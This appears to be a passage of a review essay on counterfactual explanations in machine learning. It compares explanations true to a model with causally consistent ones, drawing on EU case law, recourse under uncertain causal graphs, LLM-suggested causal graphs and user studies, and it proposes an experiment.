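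One argument for ignoring the correlations between features altogether is that some people may find the explanation easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of Shapley values that draws every missing feature independently, which makes unrealistic combinations of features even more common. The analysts in its study rated this version the clearest.

### When the reader wants advice

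The other reply concerns readers. One reason Chen and colleagues give for being true to the model is that refused applicants may want to understand what they would have to change to get a loan. But what they would have to change is a W-type question. A customer who learns that exercise has a Shapley value of 0 could reasonably conclude that exercising more won't get her the discount, but she would be wrong if exercise improves sleep.

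Tull and colleagues give an example in which the model is perfect. It correctly gives someone a 15% chance of a stroke within five years. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simpler one, then gives these scores:

- age: −0.3
- profession: +0.2
- exercise habits: +0.2
- body mass index: −0.1.

Tull and colleagues say it would be foolish to choose a course of action from these numbers. Changing one feature may change the others, and the model may have learned a spurious association that is useful for prediction but not for prevention. LIME's numbers are meant to describe the model, so this isn't a flaw in the method.

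They propose labelling such explanations as M-type. Labels would help, because an applicant who reads "if your savings had been £15,000, you would have got the loan" can't tell which kind of claim it is. Wachter and colleagues stated that their explanations don't rely on the causal structure of the world, but an applicant who sees only that sentence wouldn't know this. Even with a label, the applicant would still lack advice on what to do. Someone like Barocas and colleagues' borrower, whose length of employment resets when she takes a better-paid job, needs to know how each option would change all her features.

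### What EU law asks for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does give people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court asked what that phrase means.

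The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to the Court of Justice's press summary, this "could in particular be appropriate", so it is one acceptable form among others.

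The court doesn't mention causal relations among the data, so it doesn't say whether other data should change when one item is varied. The most natural reading is M-type, since what varies is the data that the company took into account. The court's stated purpose supports this reading, because it says people need the information mainly to express their point of view and contest the decision. Date of birth and sex are among the examples of relevant data in the case. If the woman learned that a different date of birth would have changed her score, she could hardly act on that, but she could use it to object.

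The words "actually applied" also bear on faithfulness. The Austrian court had found signs that the company's information was false, because it suggested very good credit standing when the real assessment had led to a refusal. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the assessment would fail for the same reason.

### Counterfactuals for text

The choice between model and world takes a new form with text, because there is often no single entry to change. Suppose a language model rates job applicants from their personal statements. To ask how it would have rated a female applicant had she been a man, one has to rewrite her statement. One could change only the words that reveal gender, or also change the education and work history if gender affects them.

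Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) took the second course when they built three sets of test cases in *LIBERTy*. They wrote an SCM for each of three tasks: screening job applicants, detecting diseases from patients' descriptions, and predicting violence against nurses at work. They drew values for the concepts in the SCM and had GPT-4o write them up as a text, following a template and the details of an invented author. For the counterfactual, they kept the template, author and other background variables fixed, changed one concept, computed its effects through the equations, and had GPT-4o write the text again. They switched off the randomness in GPT-4o's writing, so the two texts differ only because of the intervention.

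They used these pairs to test methods that estimate how much each concept affects a model's prediction. One measure, order-faithfulness, is how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. Asking a language model to edit the text scored 0.49 on average. The best method, which finds a similar existing text with the desired value of the concept, scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues tried four editing prompts and got the best results when they told the language model to hold the concept's causes fixed but let its effects vary.

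On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, editing did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because people wrote that benchmark's counterfactuals by editing the reviews, and language models imitate such edits well. A benchmark therefore favours methods that use its definition of a counterfactual. In *LIBERTy*, the matching methods also draw their texts from the same SCM that produced the correct answers, while the editing model has to infer how one concept affects another. The SCMs are plausible inventions, and Toker and colleagues don't present them as the true causal structure of hiring or disease.

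Their results for gender show why an auditor should be careful with such counterfactuals. In the hiring SCM, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing gender still shifts the true quality ratings by 0.369 on their scale, and it shifts GPT-4o's ratings by 0.208. A model that ignored every sign of gender and judged education and experience correctly would also show a shift. An auditor therefore can't tell from GPT-4o's shift whether it responds to gender itself. To find out, the auditor needs the less realistic text in which only the signs of gender change.

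Structural counterfactuals can also be entirely about a model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the language model as the SCM. A language model can choose each word by adding random noise to the score of every candidate and taking the highest, and this noise serves as the SCM's background variables. Given a sentence that the model has produced, the method infers noise that would have led to it, alters the model, and generates the sentence again with the same noise. These are the three steps of Pearl's procedure, but they use the model's own equations and so require no assumptions about causes outside the model. In the experiments, common ways of altering a language model had considerable unwanted side effects on the text it generated.

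## What if the causal structure is unknown or wrong?

Wachter and colleagues left causality out partly because they doubted that a company could build an accurate causal model of its customers. The causal methods described so far either take such a model as given or fit one to data, so the objection applies to all of them. How serious it is depends on what is missing:

- **The graph.** The insurer can't tell from its records whether exercise improves sleep or sleep drives exercise.
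- **The equations.** The graph may be right and the equations wrong. On a salary of £50,000, the loan applicant would have £13,000 in savings if her thrift adds a fixed sum, but £13,750 if it acts as a savings rate.
- **The individual's response.** Someone who knows the graph and the average effect of every intervention may still not know what a change would have done for one particular person.

Experiments can reveal the graph, and more data can improve estimates of average effects. In general, neither can settle an individual's response.

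### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The earlier example of a course that may help nobody, or help half the students and harm the rest, shows why. Let X be 1 if a student takes the course, let Y be 1 if she passes the exam, and let U be a fair coin that is independent of X. The two possibilities are

Y := U
Y := X xor U,

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. Under both models, half the students pass whether or not they take the course, and this is true whether they choose for themselves or an experimenter assigns them. Now take a student who skipped the course and failed, so that X = 0 and Y = 0. Both models imply that her U is 0. If she had taken the course, she would still have failed under the first equation, but she would have passed under the second. To find out which is right, one would have to observe the same student both with and without the course.

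Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a similar pair of models to prove that, without knowing the true structural equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will achieve recourse. This holds for any amount and type of data. In their example, the two models give values for one feature that differ by K, which can be any whole number, so the error has no upper limit.

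Many causal methods avoid the problem by assuming additive noise. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows how strong this assumption is. In its example, a randomised trial finds that health is normally distributed at every dose of a drug, with variance 1 and a mean of 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, well below average. The trial is consistent with very different scores for Alice had she taken dose 6.

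| Assumption | Alice's health at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank (additive noise) | 6.9 |
| Ranks partly persist (correlation 0.61) | 8.0 on average |
| Ranks reverse above dose 5 | 12.6 |

A reversal is far-fetched for the loan applicant, since it would mean that the thriftiest people on £40,000 become the least thrifty on £50,000. Partial persistence is quite plausible, and it would leave her with less than the £13,000 that additive noise predicts.

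De Lara proposes keeping the two kinds of claim separate. An analyst first fixes the distribution of outcomes at each dose, which experiments can test, and then chooses how to pair a person's outcomes across doses, which experiments can't test. Changing the pairing doesn't affect the testable part. De Lara notes that the statistician Dawid called such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. He replies that people need these counterfactuals to define harm, credit and fairness to individuals, so analysts should state which pairing they chose.

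### Advice that allows for error in the equations

We can still aim for a high chance of success. Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to do this, and both require the causal graph.

The first keeps the assumption of additive, normally distributed noise but doesn't commit to one equation. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Curves that fit the data get a high probability, and the curves disagree more where data are sparse. The method samples many possible results of an action and runs the lender's model h on each. If h gives a score between 0 and 1 and the lender approves at 0.5, the action must satisfy

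E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ √Var[h],

where γ sets the level of caution. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected score must be at least 0.6.

The subpopulation method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action can't affect. This avoids claims about the individual. But like the causal proximity loss, the method doesn't account for what is particular to the loan applicant, so it too would result in a higher salary target than she needs. The average is the better guide if her background variables are likely to change before she reapplies.

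Karimi and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary regressions that produce a single equation for each feature. They used three small artificial SCMs and a larger one modelled on German credit data. The percentages show how often the advice worked under the true equations. The last column gives the size of the recommended change relative to the features' ranges.

| Method | Linear | Curved | Noise not additive | Loan | Loan: size of change |
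|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4% |
| Kernel regression (fits curves) | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Subpopulation | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7% |

The loan figures are for a lender that uses logistic regression. Advice based on linear regression worked 80% of the time when the lender used a neural network instead, and 94% of the time when it used a random forest. Wrong equations therefore do much more damage in some settings than in others.

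Much of the probabilistic methods' advantage probably comes from their safety margin. The regressions recommend the smallest change they predict will reach the threshold, so a slight error can lead to a refusal. Karimi and colleagues didn't test regressions with a margin added.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Another option is to calculate the best and worst cases that the data allow. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) does this for features with a limited number of values. The method needs the causal graph but no equations, and it allows for hidden common causes.

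Their method sorts people by how they would respond. If X and Y are yes-or-no features, there are only four types: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. The equation Y := U describes a population of the two "always" types, and Y := X xor U describes a population of the other two. The student who skipped the course and failed either would have failed anyway or would have passed with the course. Any mixture of these types fits the data, so her chance of passing with the course could be anything from 0 to 100%.

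A larger average effect narrows the range. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of students pass without the course and 90% pass with it. The course must then help at least 40% of all students. Those students are among the 50% who would fail without it, so a student who failed without the course would have had at least an 80% chance of passing with it.

With several features, a linear program finds the lowest and highest expected score over all mixtures of types that fit the data. If the lowest is above the lender's threshold, the action works on average. But hidden common causes can make the bounds too wide to be useful. If the 50% and 90% came from students who chose whether to take the course, those who took it may have been stronger already, and the range for the student who failed goes back to 0 to 100%. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that knowing some pairs of features share no hidden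 cause can tighten the bounds. The number of types also grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no feature with three yes-or-no causes has 256 types, and one with five has more than four billion.

Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, compares several bounding methods in thousands of simulations and attributes their limited use to a shortage of such comparisons and of accessible software. He also gives an example in which a teaching programme has an average effect close to zero, but the bounds show that it helped between 12% and 23% of pupils.

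### Advice that works under several graphs

All these methods assume that the causal graph is known and correct. Observational data usually narrow the choice only to a set of graphs, called a Markov equivalence class, that imply the same pattern of independence among the features. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph.

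Li and colleagues search for such actions automatically. They fit a Gaussian-process model to every candidate graph and look for the least demanding action that succeeds under all the graphs, or under a chosen share of them. They compared this with picking one candidate graph at random and treating it as correct. Each row in the table covers 1,000 refused people, and each cell shows how many received advice and how many of those succeeded by following it under the true model. In the last column, an action had to succeed under at least 80% of the graphs for the artificial data and 50% for the loan data.

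| Data | One random graph | All graphs | A share of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 557 of 945 | 896 of 906 | 882 of 925 |
| 10 features, 10 graphs | 367 of 683 | 507 of 548 | 349 of 688 |
| 20 features, 20 graphs | 181 of 433 | 251 of 341 | 184 of 436 |
| Loan, 4 graphs, savings can change directly | 912 of 946 | 925 of 937 | 909 of 937 |
| Loan, 8 graphs, savings can't | 121 of 143 | 17 of 19 | 186 of 202 |

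With three features, advice based on one randomly chosen causal graph failed about 40% of the time, while advice required to work under every candidate graph failed 1% of the time. With 20 features, requiring advice to work under every graph still produced the most successes, though fewer people received advice and the recommended changes were about 30% larger. Allowing advice to fail under a fifth of the graphs was no better than choosing one graph at random, because the true graph could be among those where the advice failed.

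On the 20-feature data, even recommendations that satisfied all the graphs failed for about a quarter of recipients, probably because Li and colleagues had fitted the equations to only 128 records. When the search used the exact equations for each graph, every recommendation that satisfied all the graphs succeeded.

Weighting the graphs unequally is risky. In a separate test with 500 people, equal weights produced advice for 205 people, and it worked for 162 of them. When Li and colleagues instead put most of the weight on a wrong graph, which they had chosen for its optimism, 258 people received advice, but it worked for only 38.

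### Is a wrong causal model worse than none?

Karimi and colleagues argue that methods without a causal model also make causal assumptions, but don't state them. One is that people can change any feature without affecting the rest. The alternative, which they had already identified in *Algorithmic Recourse*, is that people can hold the other features constant without effort. A causal graph makes the assumptions explicit, so applicants and lenders can challenge them. This argument is a reply to critics who might think it safer to do without a causal model. It applies to counterfactual explanations offered as advice, but not to those that only describe the model.

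Advice based on no causal model can be better than advice based on a wrong one. Suppose the insurer's average customer can change only her exercise and needs a total of 3.

| Advice | If exercise improves sleep | If sleep drives exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise exercise to 1.875 (assumes it improves sleep) | Discount | Refusal |
| Raise exercise to 3 (assumes no effect on sleep) | Discount, with more effort than necessary | Discount |

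The advice that ignores causation succeeds in both cases because the side effect, if there is one, helps her. If exercise harmed sleep, with a correlation of −0.6, raising exercise to 3 would lower her sleep to −1.8 and leave her total at 1.2. Ignoring causation is therefore safe unless side effects work against the person.

Experiments on recourse rarely compare causal methods with non-causal ones. Karimi and colleagues excluded non-causal methods because it was unclear whether the other features should be free to change and, if not, what cost to assign to holding them constant. Li and colleagues compared only causal methods with one another. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks.

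Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured the harm of ignoring causation. They looked for causes of a network's prediction, meaning minimal sets of features that would alter the prediction if changed, possibly with some other features held fixed. In a case study of the main American food-assistance programme, treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9% of these were spurious. However, they used their own causal model to decide which causes were spurious, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy.

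*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests a causal feature-scoring method on graphs in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the arrows are missing, extra or reversed. Extra arrows did little harm. This makes sense, because a method that fits its equations to data can give an extra arrow an effect close to zero, but it can't recover an effect that the graph rules out.

Leaving out the causal graph doesn't necessarily mean treating features as independent. A generative model without a graph may instead follow the correlations in its training data, which is also an assumption that can be wrong. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) edits images of a pendulum and its shadow with a correct graph, an incorrect graph and no graph. Without a graph, changing one attribute could still alter the shadow because the attributes were strongly correlated in the training images.

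### Where causal graphs come from

Apart from people's labels on individual counterfactuals, the usual source of causal constraints is a graph drawn by an expert. Discovery algorithms take less work. The PC algorithm, which Markou and colleagues use, starts by linking all features, removes links where statistical tests find independence, and then directs the remaining links where it can. Such tests rely on assumptions, for example that no two causal effects cancel out exactly. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore advises treating the resulting graphs as candidate hypotheses.

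Some developers claim less for the graphs they learn. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* presents its graphs as plausibility constraints rather than universally valid causal models, which made it possible to run the method on 140 datasets. This is honest, but it means we have no special reason to trust the resulting explanations to predict what will happen when someone acts on them.

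*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network to predict counterfactuals directly from observational data, without a causal graph. The two exam models show that data alone can't determine counterfactuals, so the network's predictions must depend partly on assumptions built into its training. *Use What You Know* (2026) presents a model that accepts partial graphs, in which the user can mark a relation as unknown. If the user gives the wrong direction for a relation and the data can't correct it, the estimated effect will also be wrong.

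Language models can suggest causal arrows from the names and descriptions of features, but researchers have struggled to tell whether the suggestions come from causal judgement or from memory of published graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models could reproduce several standard test graphs almost perfectly with no contextual information, and did worse on larger graphs. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced nearly all of "Asia", a small textbook network about lung disease, from memory, but showed little or no memory of four others. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) reports that a method relying on a language model's own knowledge did worse on a dataset that the model was unlikely to have seen. A model is also less likely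 to have seen a bank's features than a textbook network such as Asia, so the arrows it suggests for them may be less reliable.

Several of these tests used small models, and current ones may do much better. But the more text a model is trained on, the more likely that text is to include the test graphs. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's interpretation of feature descriptions with statistical evidence, suggests checking for this by giving the features neutral names such as X₁ and X₂ and seeing whether the model still produces the published graph.

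The published graphs may be wrong. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asks language models about one pair of features at a time, and warns that its reference graphs may reflect experts' choices about how much detail to include, so some answers it counts as errors may be correct. Judging pairs separately can also produce a loop, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A. Most of the methods described here can't use a graph with loops.

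### What partial knowledge can secure

Some advice needs very little causal knowledge. An ordinary counterfactual explanation is sound if the feature it changes affects no other feature, so the loan applicant can rely on "save another £4,000" even if nobody knows how salary affects savings. In the loan study's true model, savings affect nothing else, which probably explains why a random graph did so well when people could change their savings directly.

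Knowing only the direction of an effect can also be enough. The applicant needs a salary of £56,000 if her savings stay the same. As long as a raise never reduces her savings, that salary will get her the loan, whatever the exact equation linking salary to savings. It may be more than she needs, since a raise could also increase her savings.

A single known ordering can also help. If the insurer knows that sleep comes before exercise, it knows that raising exercise can't change sleep. The customer therefore needs an exercise score of 3 whether or not a hidden factor affects both. Knowing that exercise comes first is less useful, because the correlation might still be due to a stressful job, in which case extra exercise wouldn't improve her sleep.

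We can do more if we know the causal order of all the features and no hidden factor affects several of them. We can then draw an arrow from each feature to every later one and use the data to estimate which effects are close to zero. With enough data, this gives the right average effect of any intervention, though not a particular individual's response.

Ruling out some graphs can also help. Li and colleagues built an example with 20 candidate graphs and 100 people who had been refused and could change only one feature. No one had an action that worked under all 20 graphs. When two graphs were ruled out, 38 people had an action that worked under all the remaining ones, and when five were ruled out, all 100 did. The graphs were removed in an order chosen to make the effect clear, so other cases may need more or different knowledge.

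This kind of knowledge can also improve the search for a causal graph. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lets experts state what they know about one feature's effect on another, without running an experiment. In tests on artificial data, these statements helped more than the usual constraints, which specify only that a causal path exists.

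## Do people learn more from causally consistent counterfactuals?

Building even a partial causal model takes work, which would be easier to justify if people understood more, or chose better actions, when their explanations obeyed the causal relations among the features. Few researchers have tested whether they do. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, of which only 21% included an evaluation by users and 7% used one to compare different methods.

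### How people imagine that something had been different

Psychologists have studied counterfactual reasoning with simple machines that work like the firing squad. Component A makes B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating, and the question is whether D would have operated if B had not. Someone who intervenes on B says yes, and someone who backtracks to A says no.

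Early results conflicted. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) report in *Back on track* that about 80% of people said yes in a 2005 study by Sloman and Lagnado, while almost everyone said no in experiments by Rips and Edwards. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that Sloman and Lagnado always asked about D before A, whereas people in Rips and Edwards's experiments mostly worked from A to D.

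The researchers first repeated the second study with 40 people and got similar answers. They then gave 320 people one machine each and fixed the order of the questions. Some machines needed both B and C to run D, and some started with everything switched off.

| First question | Backtracked | Intervened | Fitted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the cause, A | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| About the effect, D | 15 | 68 | 77 |

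Backtracking was less than half as common when the first question was about the effect. About half of the answers fitted neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people think through only part of a system at a time.

Wording also affects whether people reason back to earlier causes. In *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, Edwards and Rips (2012) asked 32 students about similar machines, telling some that a component "had not operated" and others that it "had failed". In the first group, 65% of students' explanations for their answers involved reasoning back to earlier causes, compared with 32% in the second, presumably because "failed" suggests a fault in the component itself. Students also reasoned back when A "always" caused B, but when A only "usually" did, they tended to assume that A had still operated and that the unreliable link was at fault. A second experiment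 with another 32 students confirmed that wording affected their answers, and Rips and Edwards's 2013 article, *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning*, reports that both wording and reliability matter.

These results suggest that a refused applicant who is told "if your savings had been £15,000, you would have got the loan" will probably imagine having the same salary but more savings, because the sentence doesn't mention salary and salary only loosely determines savings. This interventional reading is the right one for advice. With other explanations, though, she may also consider causes that the explanation doesn't mention. In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), people learned what a fictional animal had eaten that day and judged how much it might have eaten instead. When the amount eaten pointed to an earlier cause, they inferred that cause and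 used it in their judgements, although nobody had told them about it.

When people imagine a change to a cause, they also let its effects change. In a machine where D needed both B and C to operate, nearly all of Gerstenberg and colleagues' participants agreed that D would have stopped without B. Their average answer was −0.9, on a scale where −1 means that D would not have operated. Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, by contrast, every other feature keeps its value. The experiment doesn't show that a loan applicant who reads about a higher salary will think of the extra savings, because the experimenters asked about D directly, and an applicant reading an explanation isn't asked how her savings would change.

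### From the model to the world

People may also mistake a statement about a model for one about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total. After reading counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions, people were more likely to believe that the features it used were causes in the real world. The explanations didn't justify this belief, since a model can predict well from correlations alone.

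In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal. This warning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The result gives some support to Tull and colleagues' proposal to label explanations that concern only the model.

The experiments measured what people believed, but didn't compare explanations that are consistent with causal relations to explanations that violate them. An explanation based on a correct causal model might leave readers equally confident, but with better reason to be. If the causal model were wrong, the added detail could make a false belief more convincing.

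### Learning to feed aliens

In the best-known comparison of two kinds of counterfactual, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) asked people to play a game in which they ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants to feed the aliens, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Players weren't told the rule, which was that plant 2 helped the pack grow only if the mixture also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given a better result.

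Kuhl and colleagues showed one group the nearest counterfactuals and another group plausible ones, which in this study meant combinations that appeared in the model's training data. They expected the second group to learn more because its members would get a better picture of the data. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

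The group with the nearest counterfactuals did better. The gap between the groups grew during the game, and in the last two rounds the differences in pack size were 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. But players in that group were no better at identifying which plants mattered. They classified an average of 2.85 of the five plants correctly, against 3.21 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also found the explanations about equally useful, with average ratings of about 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5.

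The study therefore found an effect on what people could do, but found none on what they could state or what they liked. A survey of opinions alone would have missed this effect. The result still needs to be replicated, as Kuhl and colleagues say. The overall interaction between group and round was small, and their quality checks removed 16 people from one group and 10 from the other.

It is also a weak test of plausibility. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the training data were a sample of 10,922 of its roughly 3.3 million records. A combination therefore counted as plausible only because it happened to be in the sample, and the data had no real patterns for the second group to learn. The plausible counterfactuals were also further from the players' own choices, and bigger changes may be harder to learn from.

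The game can't test whether causal consistency helps people learn. Kuhl and colleagues point out that players could make every change and that changing one plant had no effect on another, so both groups saw only causally feasible counterfactuals. Players also have no expectations about alien plants for an explanation to violate, whereas most people would find an explanation odd if it made a loan applicant younger.

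### What people like

Studies of preference agree that people want changes they could make. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 participants chose among counterfactuals while the researchers gradually made the preferred one more demanding. Past a point that varied by feature, participants rejected it as no longer feasible. These limits concern the size of a change in income or credit score, and don't show whether people care how the two affect each other.

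The dataset that Domnich and colleagues built for their 2024 paper comes closest to testing causal consistency. They wrote 30 scenarios, mostly based on the output of real counterfactual methods, and 206 people rated each for satisfaction and seven other qualities. Some scenarios changed two features that most people regard as connected, such as hours studied and average grade. The features moved together in some of these scenarios and in conflicting directions in others.

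That is the right kind of contrast, but the scenarios also differed in length, fairness, the size of the changes and much else. Domnich and colleagues report averages and correlations over all 30, so the effect of the conflict alone is hard to see. They also defined consistency as the absence of contradictions within the explanation, which is broader than obeying causal relations. In one scenario, a person at risk of diabetes must lower her glucose from 173 to 130 and raise her insulin from 160 to 181. Insulin lowers glucose, so the two changes fit together causally. But the scenario also gives the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, and a careful reader might rate the advice lower for taking her outside it.

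In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the ratings of the 196 people who passed the quality checks to estimate how much satisfaction rose with each of the other ratings when the rest stayed the same.

| One point more on | All ratings included | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
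| Feasibility | +0.36 | – |
| Trust | +0.36 | – |
| Completeness | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| Consistency | +0.07 | +0.32 |

"Feasibility" here means that the actions seem practical and realistic, and "trust" means believing that they would work. Consistency seems to matter little when the model includes these two ratings, but a good deal when it leaves them out. One explanation is that people who notice a conflict conclude that the advice can't be followed or won't work, so consistency has its effect through feasibility and trust. It is just as possible that people form one overall impression and rate everything similarly. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario together, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

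Neither rating measures whether the advice works. People may trust advice that would fail, and nobody in the study tried to follow any. In one scenario, the advice to a 31-year-old woman is to raise her education from high school to a Bachelor's degree, with no mention that she would be older when she finished. Mahajan and colleagues would count this as a violation, but readers can easily add the years, so the omission may do no harm. A less familiar side effect, such as the drop in temperature when farmers move a rice paddy uphill, would be easier to miss.

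Researchers can judge whether a change is possible without asking people. Asemota and Hooker's method compares the change with recorded changes over time. Researchers could then check whether the changes people rate as feasible are the ones others have made.

### Liking and understanding come apart

According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), most other user studies compare counterfactual explanations with no explanation or with another type, such as causal explanations. In this literature, a "causal explanation" states why the system did what it did and is unrelated to a causal graph of the features. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for example, 17 people ranked causal and counterfactual explanations of events in a smart home. Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show whether a counterfactual should obey causal relations.

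These studies show why the choice of measure matters. Domnich and colleagues' 2025 paper describes one experiment in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's ability to predict the system, and another in which they improved comprehension but didn't reliably raise confidence or trust. *Features of Explainability* (2022) adds that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex causal mechanisms, so their own reports of understanding may be inaccurate.

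Predicting a decision also differs from knowing how to change it, which is what a refused applicant needs to know. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* mentions a study in which people were less accurate at finding a change that would alter the outcome than at predicting the outcome from the features.

### An experiment that would isolate causal consistency

None of these studies varies causal consistency while holding everything else constant, although such a study may exist elsewhere. An experiment could do this with the health insurer's two causal models, because they produce exactly the same data.

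Suppose participants advise customers who need exercise and sleep to total 3 but can change only their exercise. The participants first watch simulated customers change their habits. Half learn from this that exercise improves sleep, and the other half learn that sleep drives exercise. Each participant then sees one of two explanations for the average customer's refusal.

| "You would have got the discount with..." | Exercise improves sleep | Sleep drives exercise |
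|---|---|---|
| exercise at 2 and sleep at 1.2 | Causally consistent | Inconsistent |
| exercise at 3 and sleep at 0 | Inconsistent | Causally consistent |

Both explanations are true of the insurer's program. They differ in distance, density and the number of features changed, but by the same amounts in both columns. If participants do better with the first explanation in the left column and with the second in the right column, those differences can't be why the better explanation changes.

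The experimenters would need several measures. They could ask participants how satisfying the explanation is, what the program would return if a clerk changed one entry in a file, and what would happen to a customer who exercised more. Finally, participants would choose exercise targets for new customers with different starting scores, and lose points for every unit of unnecessary effort. The customers need to be new because, in three of the four cells, participants could earn the original customer's discount by copying the exercise figure from the explanation, regardless of what they had understood.

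Someone who thinks explanations should be true to the model would expect causal consistency to help with questions about customers but not with questions about files. It might even hurt with questions about files, because an explanation that changes two entries together makes it harder to see the effect of each.

Participants may already believe that exercise improves sleep, and ignore what the simulation shows them. A second version with invented features would avoid this problem, and comparing the two versions would show whether breaking a familiar causal relation confuses people more than breaking one they have just learned. The alien zoo could be used for the second version if feeding the aliens one plant changed how much they ate of another. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* already uses much of the procedure. In its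 four experiments, which cover familiar and unfamiliar domains, people judge how helpful explanations are and then predict the AI's decisions in new cases.

The experiment would need many more participants than Kuhl and colleagues' study, which had usable data from 74 people. Dividing 74 people among the cells of the table would put fewer than 20 in each.
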